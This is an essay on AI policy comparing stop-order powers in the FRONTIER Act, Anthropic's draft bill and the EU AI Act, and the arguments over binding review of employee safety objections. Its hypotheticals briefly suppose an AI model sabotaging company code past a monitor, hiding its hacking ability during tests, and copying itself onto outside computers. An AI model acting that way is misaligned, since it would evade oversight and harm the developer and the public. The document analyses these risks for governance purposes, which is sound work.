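The later deadlines are tight for the government. If the company asks for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, only five days remain to issue a final order. If the Secretary still hasn't decided by day 45, the provisional order lapses. On a plain reading, the Secretary could then issue neither a final order nor a second provisional order on the same facts.

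An order can be limited to particular users, purposes or means of access, and it can apply only while a specified safeguard is missing. The Secretary could therefore turn the reviewers' recommendation into an order almost word for word, by barring the model from the security code until the monitor catches an agreed share of sabotaged samples. The order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the company meets them. The company can also apply to have it lifted, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer.

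Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on the model's outputs. A company therefore could not escape an order by fine-tuning the model and renaming it.

Breaking an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day, more than twice the average daily revenue of the smallest company that would have to hire an IVO (a licensed private assessor). A very rich company might still decide that a launch was worth the fine, but anyone who wilfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

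The company could challenge a provisional order in court only by arguing that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, was unconstitutional. After a final order, it could sue in the federal district court in Washington, but the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. The judge could overturn an order that was "arbitrary" or unlawful. American judges who apply this test usually ask whether the official considered the evidence and gave a reasonable explanation, not whether they would have made the same choice. An order could therefore survive even if good experts disagreed about the danger.

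A Secretary who let a provisional order expire without issuing a final one would never have to defend the provisional order's factual basis in court, so a company could lose 45 days of sales because of a mistake that no judge had examined.

The bill also gives the Secretary wide freedom to ignore technical staff. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need that official's agreement. The duty to prepare a technical assessment before making a finding applies only if the department has published methods for judging such risks, so a Secretary could avoid it by publishing none.

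### How an objection could lead to an order

An employee could not apply for a stop order or require the Secretary to consider one. But section 8 doesn't limit where the Secretary's information may come from, so an employee's report could prompt an order if an official read it and believed it. However, no official has to read it, and the same is true of incident reports from members of the public.

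An IVO has a better chance of getting the Secretary's attention. If it determines that shortcomings in a client's safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The deadline runs from that determination, so an IVO that learned about the monitor on the first of the month and spent eight days repeating the test could wait until the 12th to make its referral. Employees at companies too small to need an IVO would not have this route.

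The Secretary would not have to issue an order after a referral, or explain a refusal. Congress would get a copy of every order within three days, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to report referrals that led to no order. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the referrals, so some officials outside the federal government might at least know that the Secretary had received a warning.

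The employee might hear nothing even if the objection succeeded. The Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions where necessary, but need not publish provisional ones. The bill also doesn't require anyone to tell the employee what happened.

### What "imminent" would leave out

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The harm must still pass the bill's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but the definition doesn't make clear whether the risk or the harm must be imminent.

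A model already in use that might cause a disaster a year from now could qualify if only the risk has to be present, but not if the harm has to be close. A court would probably give some weight to the ordinary meaning of "imminent", which favours the second reading, but the definition's wording also allows the first.

Anthropic's draft uses the same phrase. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, pointed out that it is unclear whether a credible 10 per cent chance of human extinction next year would be enough for an order under it. A cyberattack almost certain to do $1.1 billion of damage tomorrow would clearly be enough, though the extinction risk is far worse.

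The researcher who objects to the monitor would probably fail on either reading. The nine misses show that some sabotage would get past the monitor, but not that the new model will attempt sabotage, that the engineers will miss it too, or that the result will be a disaster of the required size. Expert reviewers could reasonably advise the company to restrict the model even if the risk they found was far below that threshold.

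The researcher from the earlier example, who thinks a model hid its hacking ability during tests, has a better case. If other evidence suggests the model can attack power grids and the company plans to release it next week, the danger is both large and close. Section 8 covers development, but an objection to a training run is hardest to fit because the model doesn't exist yet and the harm may depend on several later decisions.

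### Anthropic's draft bill

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic was circulating the confidential draft in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October. The draft's threshold for harm is similar to the FRONTIER Act's, but the danger has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

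The main difference is that Commerce would need a court order to stop a model. The Secretary would have to approve a detailed case and take it to the federal district court in Washington. According to Wiblin, the government would have to explain specifically how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that no less restrictive measure would prevent it. An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove the whole case again to renew it.

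The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the independent evaluators, as Hashim explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026). The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. If the expert evidence was evenly balanced, Commerce would probably lose. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same evidence might be enough to sustain an order if the Secretary had explained it reasonably.

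Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours, as IVOs would under the FRONTIER Act. They would register with the department but wouldn't need a licence, and the companies they assessed could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Business Today reports that the draft would also require developers to maintain whistleblower protections. Those protections might encourage an employee to come forward, but only Commerce could take the case to court, so the employee's objection would go no further if the department chose not to pursue it.

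### The dispute over the draft

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, compared the two bills in remarks reprinted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, but said it gave the government much weaker powers than the FRONTIER Act to stop models and to write detailed rules as the technology changes. Bullock thought weakening those powers might make sense if one didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly.

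Bullock also found improvements in the draft, which specifies that auditors work with a developer continuously and gives them better access to information. But Bullock thought that without licensing, auditors would compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. This matters more under Anthropic's draft than under a system with government inspectors, because Commerce might depend on the auditors for the evidence it needed in court.

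Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi blog, was much more critical. He argued that Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than it worried about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. The draft also offered less than the FRONTIER Act, itself a compromise from the summer, even though several serious AI incidents had since strengthened the case for regulation.

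Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft explicitly tells the judge to consider the harm from stopping a model but not the harm from letting it continue. This imbalance may matter less in practice, because Commerce's whole case would be about the catastrophe it wanted to prevent. But a company could still use the instruction to argue that its definite loss of revenue should outweigh a disaster that might not happen.

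Wiblin's main concern was that a single official could prevent any case from reaching court. If the Commerce Secretary was friendly with a reckless company, or didn't believe the warning, nobody else could ask the judge for an order. Wiblin suggested letting state attorneys general petition the same court. This is a good answer to an inactive Secretary, and it keeps the judge as a protection against abuse, but it would not help if the standard of proof was too high for anyone to meet.

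Wiblin nevertheless thought Anthropic had good reason to distrust the executive branch. Some officials in the Trump administration had been very hostile to the company and might use a broad power to stop research to extract political concessions, while ignoring dangerous research elsewhere.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied in a statement that thezvi reprinted. He said the aim was for courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical dangers. He said the power to halt a model was substantial, so courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that the government could never use the power. He pointed out that the draft would let a court halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its release. He also said Anthropic had taken the harm threshold from California law and was open to reconsidering it.

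Mowshowitz welcomed the coverage of internal use but rejected the comparison with workplace safety. Under the workplace law, a court can issue a temporary order before it hears from the employer. The harm from a factory accident is also usually limited, which may not be true of losing control of an advanced AI system. Mowshowitz wanted the government to be able to take a model down before arguing about it.

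The choice between the two bills depends partly on whether a legislator worries more about stopping a safe model or about stopping a dangerous one too late. Suppose a judge needs two weeks to hear the government's evidence. Waiting prevents an unjustified interruption if the model is safe, but if it is already copying itself onto outside computers, an order two weeks later may be useless. A law could address both problems by letting Commerce order a stop of a few days and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer, but neither bill does quite that.

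### What the EU can order

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission wider powers than either American bill would give Commerce, at least over models on the European market. Articles 90 to 93 set out four stages, though the Commission can begin without the first:

1. Under Article 90, the scientific panel, a group of independent experts whom the Commission selects, can send the EU AI Office a reasoned alert. One ground is a suspicion that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level".
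2. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and other information from the company.
3. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if the information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a large-scale risk. It can demand access to the model and appoint outside experts to do the work.
4. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the company to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

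Article 93 calls the last stage a "request", but a company that refuses can face the fines described earlier.

Withdrawal stops further supply, and recall reaches copies already in use. A company can easily recall a model that customers use through its servers, because it can switch off their access, but it can't retrieve copies that people have downloaded. If a company plans to publish a model's weights, an order before release is therefore far more useful than a recall.

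To demand measures against a systemic risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that raises a "serious and substantiated concern". It doesn't have to prove that a disaster is imminent or would kill a certain number of people. Systemic risks include foreseeable large-scale harm to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights. For a restriction or recall, Article 93 requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", though the Commission must also respect the EU's general principle of proportionality. An objection about widespread fraud could meet these tests even if no single incident caused close to $1 billion in damage.

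The company normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, unless the matter is too urgent. The AI Office can open a structured dialogue, in which the company may offer to improve its safeguards. The Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the case. If the Commission imposes a measure instead, the company usually has about two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

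An employee can't order an evaluation or send a formal panel alert, but can report a concern through the AI Office's whistleblower tool. A specialist on the panel who learned of the concern could investigate it and propose an alert. Neither the office nor the Commission has to act on an alert, though an alert from independent experts would be harder to dismiss than one person's report.

These enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the act. The information requests of late August are the only publicly known use of the powers in Articles 90 to 93. No restriction, withdrawal or recall appears to have followed, so nobody knows how quickly the Commission would act in an emergency or how much evidence the courts would demand.

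The act's focus on models sold in Europe also seriously limits these powers. The Commission would probably have trouble ordering an American company to keep a purely internal model, like the one in the monitor case, away from its own code, even if the AI Office fully agreed with the researcher's analysis.

### The June 2026 suspension

In June 2026, the United States government stopped a model without a law designed for that purpose. It used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals.

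At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

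The letter cited laws on civilian technology that could have intelligence uses, but gave no specific reason. Anthropic inferred that the government believed it had found a way around the models' safeguards. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would have required Lutnick to describe the dangerous circumstances with "reasonable particularity" and state what would end the order.

Commerce used an "is-informed letter", a notice to a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented extension of export controls to AI models and access to them. A congressional letter to Lutnick on 18 June said this appeared to be a significant new use of the law and raised important questions for the rest of the industry (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

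The restrictions ended in two stages:

- On 26 June, Commerce allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which said that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Anthropic described the approved users as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune (2026) reported.
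- On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks", meaning the risks that the technology would reach the wrong people. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the statement. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a letter described by DW. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick also said the government had spent the two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. That phrase could describe a technical fix, a political condition or both. Without the original evidence and a record of what changed, outsiders can't tell whether the suspension removed a real danger.

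Anthropic had few good ways to contest the order. It could apply for licences or negotiate. Commerce's export regulations allow some appeals to the head of its export control bureau, but an appeal doesn't normally put the action on hold. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts decisions made under it from the usual court test of whether an agency acted reasonably. Anthropic could still have argued that the order was unconstitutional or exceeded the Secretary's legal authority, but the case would probably have outlasted the suspension.

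S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the June decision and that the law didn't require them to.

Export controls are a poor tool for the monitor case because they depend on who gets access and where, not on what the model does. The June order left Anthropic's American employees legally free to use both models, so they could have kept running a model even if the danger had been that it would sabotage the company's code.

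Section 8 would only partly prevent a repeat. It would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave another reason, such as foreign espionage, could argue that section 8 didn't apply. According to Cimino, Anthropic's draft would also leave the government's export controls and other national security powers in place.

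### The bills after the November elections

Neither American proposal had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act was still before the House, and Trahan was reportedly rewriting it. On 5 November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described Anthropic's proposal as "an early, private draft", which Anthropic had promised to revise.

The old Congress can still pass a bill before Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but it has very little time. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said that only one bill had a chance of passing before 2027. It was being prepared in the Senate by Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. Thune will stop being majority leader when the Senate changes hands, so the bill may lose some of its advantage if it hasn't passed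 by then.

House Democrats had begun planning a select committee on AI that they would create if they won the chamber, with the power to compel evidence, according to IAPP. Such a committee could demand the records behind the June suspension or call a company's researchers to testify, but it could not stop a model. Any new power to do that would need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

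The hardest part of the negotiations may be preemption, which means overriding state law. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Representative Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws it targets. California might argue in court that a duty already in force is not "new". States could still enforce laws that apply to everyone, laws that protect children and laws that regulate how people use AI.

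The two proposals differ on whether a state could stop a model. The FRONTIER Act's rule about exclusive powers binds only federal officials, and stop orders are not among the three areas where it preempts state law, so a state court could probably still halt a dangerous project under general law. Anthropic's draft has a clause that was probably meant to take away states' power to suspend a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Wiblin noted that, as written, the clause isn't connected to the part that overrides state law, so it might have no effect.

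Eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order barring further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist, according to thezvi. If Congress removed the states' power to seek such orders, a researcher who couldn't interest the Commerce Secretary could no longer turn to a state attorney general for one.

Anthropic had taken a stricter position on preemption in June, when it said Congress should not override state law without a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports. Critics argued that the October draft fell short of that standard. Cimino answered that Anthropic still wanted narrow preemption and would make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. A state could then require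 a company to have an off switch, but it is unclear whether the state could order the company to use it.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) raised a similar problem with the FRONTIER Act's predecessor, the Great American AI Act. Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it harmful overall. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause lists specific subjects and exceptions. Whether trading state rules for federal ones is worthwhile depends heavily on enforcement, because a state that gives up its own audit and reporting rules would have to rely on a Commerce Secretary who may choose not to act.

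## Should the review be binding? The arguments and the replies

People who argue about binding review often have different duties in mind. A law could require officials to examine an objection, require the company to wait while they do, or require the company to obey their conclusion. Legislators can adopt any of these without the others. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue a binding order, but no official would have to read the employee's warning that might justify one. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a company would have to wait for a government evaluation, up to a deadline, but could then ignore the result.

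In the monitor case, a duty to examine would have a specialist examine the nine misses. A duty to wait would keep the new model away from the code during the examination. If the specialist and the company's leaders still disagreed at the end, only a duty to obey would matter. Most of the public argument is about the duty to obey, and some of it doesn't apply to the other two.

### Competition and unwelcome advice

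Supporters of binding power most often argue that a company that delays a model loses ground to competitors that don't, and that a company free to ignore advice will usually do so when following it would hurt the business too much. They conclude that advice will fail when the recommended delay is long, and that only a rule binding every company can be relied on.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers endorsed the first premise by signing the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which states that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The signatories include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

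The letter is much weaker support for the conclusion. Its signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for binding review, or even for a slowdown yet, as thezvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They also disagreed among themselves. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the new tools would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he believed a plan was better than a panicked response to a crisis.

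In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block the release of dangerous models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined a broader law that would also let the government block training and internal use. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his reason: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." The think tank Third Way makes the same case in *Check Before Launch*, arguing that companies can withdraw from voluntary testing whenever they like.

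David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, responded to an earlier Amodei essay by saying that the companies asking for a slowdown could simply slow down. His September post, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier and should "stop pretending" they needed anyone's permission. Anthropic's actions since then lend his reply some support. The company postponed pretraining its next model from November to January and stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

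So competition does not make restraint impossible. But Anthropic chose that delay itself and its leaders believed in it, so it is poor evidence of how a company would treat advice its leaders thought mistaken, particularly from outsiders a week before a launch.

### People who had no say

A second argument is about who bears the risk. If a model causes a catastrophe, most of the victims will be people who never agreed to the risk and had no share in the profits. A company that bears only part of the harm will accept more risk than those people would, so the final decision should belong to someone who answers to them.

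In the earlier example, a one-month pause cost $100 million and avoided $250 million of expected harm, so it was worthwhile for society as a whole. But suppose the company would bear the whole cost of the pause and only a fifth of the damage from a disaster. Pausing would then cost the company $100 million and save it only $50 million in expected harm, so it would have a financial reason not to pause.

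Amodei comes close to making this argument. He wrote in June that AI would soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that society must have a say in how the technology is used. He also worried that within six to 12 months a badly behaved swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The public seems to want protection of this kind. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites polling in which four in five Americans wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development. The polling shows support for rules in general, but it doesn't show what people think of stop orders.

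Sacks's answer is product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm from their products. If customers and victims can sue, the company already has a reason to be careful. In the example, liability would be enough if the company expected to pay for more than 40 per cent of the damage, because the payments it expected to avoid by pausing would then exceed the cost of the pause. However, a company can't pay out more than it owns, and courts may struggle to trace an attack to a particular model. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and thinks neither is enough alone.

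A better reply is that delay also harms people who had no say. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research as much as Amodei expects, some patients will die because a useful model arrived late. The argument therefore supports letting the public's representatives decide, but it doesn't show that they should usually choose to stop. It also gives no special authority to technical reviewers, whom nobody elected.

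### Why staff might stay silent

Employees take a personal risk when they object. If the company can ignore the reviewers' opinion, the employee may bear that risk for nothing, so an advisory body will receive fewer warnings than a binding one. Beri and Baker's cases support these premises fairly well, since most of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation and many had doubted that anyone would act on their report.

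But the NRC's experience counts against the conclusion. An office director there can change the disputed position, yet few of the staff surveyed were willing to file a differing professional opinion. Binding power could even make retaliation more likely. A manager might forgive a researcher whose objection led to an awkward letter, but be much less forgiving if the objection stopped a launch.

Anonymity and protection from dismissal would directly reduce the risk to employees who object, whether or not the review is binding. The argument supports a duty to examine and answer objections more strongly than it supports binding review, since employees have little reason to send an objection if they doubt anyone will read it.

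### What reviewers don't know

The first argument against making the review binding is that an outsider who can overrule the developer will make worse decisions. Deciding whether to stop a model requires detailed knowledge of the model, its safeguards and the harm a delay would cause, and the developer has most of that knowledge.

Amodei raises this problem himself in his June essay. He cites the "Hayekian point", after the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated economic trade-offs. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

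The case against binding review also has academic support. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell examined whether governments could license frontier models the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines, on the basis of required experiments. They found several reasons to think a simple version would fit badly. In a 2024 summary of the paper, Carpenter mentions deep uncertainty about the harms and the difficulty of defining the product. A drug company tests a fixed molecule, whereas an AI company can give the same model new tools and permissions every week.

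One answer is that the person who objects also works for the developer. The researcher in the monitor case knows the test, the code and the engineers' workload, so the reviewers are choosing between two informed accounts from inside the company. The reviewers also have less at stake in the launch than the executives do. Amodei's preferred answer is to give outside evaluators desks and nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic and OpenAI promised this in September, but thezvi reports that neither has delivered all of it, because both companies have intellectual property to protect.

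The FAA, Amodei's model for the new regulator, could have refused to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, but it did not know enough to see that it should. It certified the aircraft in 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. The House transportation committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA and that the agency's oversight was grossly insufficient. Reviewers need evidence to use binding power well, so a right to records may matter more at first than a right to issue orders.

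### Mistaken stops and foreign competitors

Reviewers will sometimes stop a model that was safe enough. The company then loses money and time, customers lose a useful product, and competitors abroad keep working. If these mistakes are common enough, binding review does more harm than good.

Sacks made this argument in August 2026 against a plan for an industry body that would test and approve models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and predicted that models would queue for tests. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his conclusion that China would win. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) adds that Amodei's law would bind only American companies. It cites Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. On one index, that model scored within 0.6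 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Amodei accepts part of this. Freedom Bunker reports that he called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. On those figures, a 45-day provisional order would use up about 12 to 25 per cent of the lead over Chinese models, and a provisional order followed by one 90-day final order would use up about 37 to 74 per cent.

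Those percentages describe the stopped company's lead. An order against one model would leave other American developers free to continue, so the country would lose much less. The main beneficiaries might be competitors in California. The national loss would be large only if reviewers stopped several leading companies at once, or if the stopped company was far ahead of the others.

Sacks's queue is a problem for a system that approves every model, but a review of objections would cover only the decisions that employees contest. If they contest three decisions out of 100, the other 97 can go ahead without waiting. Amodei himself wants drug regulators to move faster. In the same June essay, he complains that a typical drug takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European system.

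Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, raise a different doubt about how much an order to stop would achieve. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and want society to put much more effort into resilience, its ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. If similar models are easy to download, stopping one company's release prevents few attacks, though an order could still prevent sabotage inside the company. The three researchers don't argue against binding review, and they accept that slowing change can provide valuable time.

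### Political use and the Pentagon dispute

An official who can stop a model controls much of a company's revenue. The official could threaten to use that power to get concessions unrelated to safety, or use it to punish a critic. Opponents of binding review conclude that nobody in government should have that power.

Several free-market groups make this argument. The Cato Institute (2026) warned that an AI equivalent of the FDA would probably punish companies that politicians disliked. The James Madison Institute, in Florida, compares pre-release checks with China's registry of algorithms. The registry began as a light requirement that applied after a product was in use, but regulators came to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology as well as its safety. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei writes at length about controlling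 AI but never discusses how to control the officials who would have the power to shut it down. This is a little unfair, since Amodei's June essay calls for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though he doesn't explain how that protection would work.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best evidence so far on how American officials might behave. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Two courts have since reached conflicting conclusions:

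- In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.
- On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

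The two rulings concern different laws, so both can stand, and neither court was judging a safety order. But companies still have little idea how much protection they would have, because one court treated the government's conduct as punishment while the other accepted a security reason for a closely related measure. The appeals court's reasoning also creates a problem for safety review, because a company must be able to change or switch off its models to obey a stop order.

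Officials could also decline to use a stop power against a company they liked. Lau and colleagues report that after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, President Trump lobbied the company's board directly, and it reinstated him. Nvidia makes chips and is not one of the developers that a review body would oversee most closely, but a reviewer who had to recommend stopping a favoured company's model might remember the episode and hesitate.

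The reply is that the government did all this without a law on AI safety. The Pentagon used its powers over suppliers, and the Commerce Department used export controls for the June suspension. A statute could be an improvement if it required evidence, published reasons and a right of appeal. The Cato Institute, which dislikes approval regimes, also argues that even strict vetting under an act of Congress would have safeguards that the White House's improvised approach lacks. But officials would follow the new procedure only if they had to, so a law that added a stop power with these safeguards and left the older powers untouched would give a hostile administration one more option.

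### Whether approval weakens responsibility

One argument against binding review is that a company's leaders may start asking whether a model will pass instead of whether it is safe. Approval would also give them an excuse if the model later caused harm. The public could then have only the government's careful judgement to rely on, because the company would worry less about its own mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that legal duties change what companies write. Anthropic prepared one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept another as its real policy, according to thezvi, who fears that companies will produce paperwork for the government in the same way. Amodei has warned that if a company follows a rigid list of safety requirements, those that matter very little may take up 95 per cent of its compliance effort. He said Anthropic had seen this problem several times with its own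 voluntary framework.

The risk is greatest when the reviewer has to approve each model. A body that only examines objections can limit its answer to the point in dispute. In the monitor case, it might tell the company that it found nothing about the monitor that would justify blocking the model, and that it had examined nothing else. The company could not honestly present that answer as a certificate of safety.

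The law can also keep the company liable after the review. Amodei wrote in November that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits if it failed to take reasonable care. If Congress followed that principle, executives who ignored a danger the reviewers missed could still be sued for it.

### Who writes the rules

Large companies know the most about frontier AI, employ the most lobbyists and can best afford to comply with complicated rules. They may therefore get rules that keep smaller competitors out, a problem known as regulatory capture. Making the review binding gives them more reason to seek influence over the review body, because it could then block a competitor's product.

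Sacks called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture for this reason. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. An assessment costing $20 million a year would take 0.4 per cent of revenue at a company that earned $5 billion, and 40 per cent at one that earned $50 million. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites as a precedent the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new major carrier.

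A definition's details can matter as much as the costs. Hot Air quotes a critic who found that sample legislation from Anthropic would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Today's frontier models use about 100 times as many, and California and New York set their limits at 10²⁶. A low threshold would cover companies nowhere near the frontier.

Huang made a related complaint in June 2025, when he told reporters in Paris that Amodei thinks AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this. Huang also said that people who want AI to be safe should develop it in the open. He was not talking about stop orders, and his preference for openness supports publishing reviews at least as much as it supports leaving companies alone.

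Higher thresholds deal with much of the problem. The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO only for the very largest developers, so a start-up selling small custom models would not need one. An objection procedure is cheaper still, since it costs a company very little until somebody objects. But exempting small companies also exempts their models, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about smaller models too, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

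Capture through people is harder to prevent. Sacks says METR is too closely connected with Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent. If he is right, that is a reason for government specialists to check METR's work, but most of those specialists come from the same few companies.

### Whether staff would write less candidly

Making the review binding could leave reviewers with worse evidence than they would have in an advisory role. They depend on what employees write down, such as test notes, warnings and doubts about a safeguard. If a sentence in a memo can lead to a stop order, employees may soften it or leave it out, and lawyers may ask to see the memo first.

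The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) makes a similar argument about companies as a whole. It holds that the American testing centre works best as a collaborator, and contrasts it with an EU system built on legal duties and penalties. thezvi notes that the risk reports companies now publish often contain embarrassing or alarming facts about their own models. A company that feared an order might leave those facts out.

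Nobody has measured this effect at an AI company. The opposite could also happen, because an engineer who knows a government reviewer may read the file has a reason to record a warning clearly, if only for self-protection.

The FAA found a partial solution for aviation. Pilots and other workers can report safety incidents in confidence to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the FAA generally doesn't use those reports for enforcement. An AI law could likewise keep routine reports about weaknesses away from the officials who issue orders. But this would not work for an objection to a launch planned for next week, because the employee wants those officials to see the evidence, and the company will know they have seen it.

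### Four designs between advice and a veto

Legislators don't have to choose between a body that can only advise and one that can stop any model. Each of these four designs assumes that someone must first examine the objection:

| Design | Must the company wait? | Must it obey? | Arguments it answers best | Arguments it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short automatic hold | Yes, for a few days | No | Cost of long mistaken stops; political use | Competition; harm to outsiders |
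| Comply or explain, with publication | Only until it answers | No | Reviewers' lack of knowledge; company's own responsibility | Competition; candour |
| Court decision | Only if a judge orders it | Yes | Political use | Lack of knowledge; candour |
| Binding power above a set risk level | Until it meets the requirement | Yes | Competition; harm to outsiders | Capture; political use |

**A short automatic hold** would stop the company from going ahead while reviewers considered the objection. It would end on a fixed date even if they hadn't finished, so an official could not use it to shut down a company for months. In the monitor case, it would prevent the company from making the review pointless by starting early.

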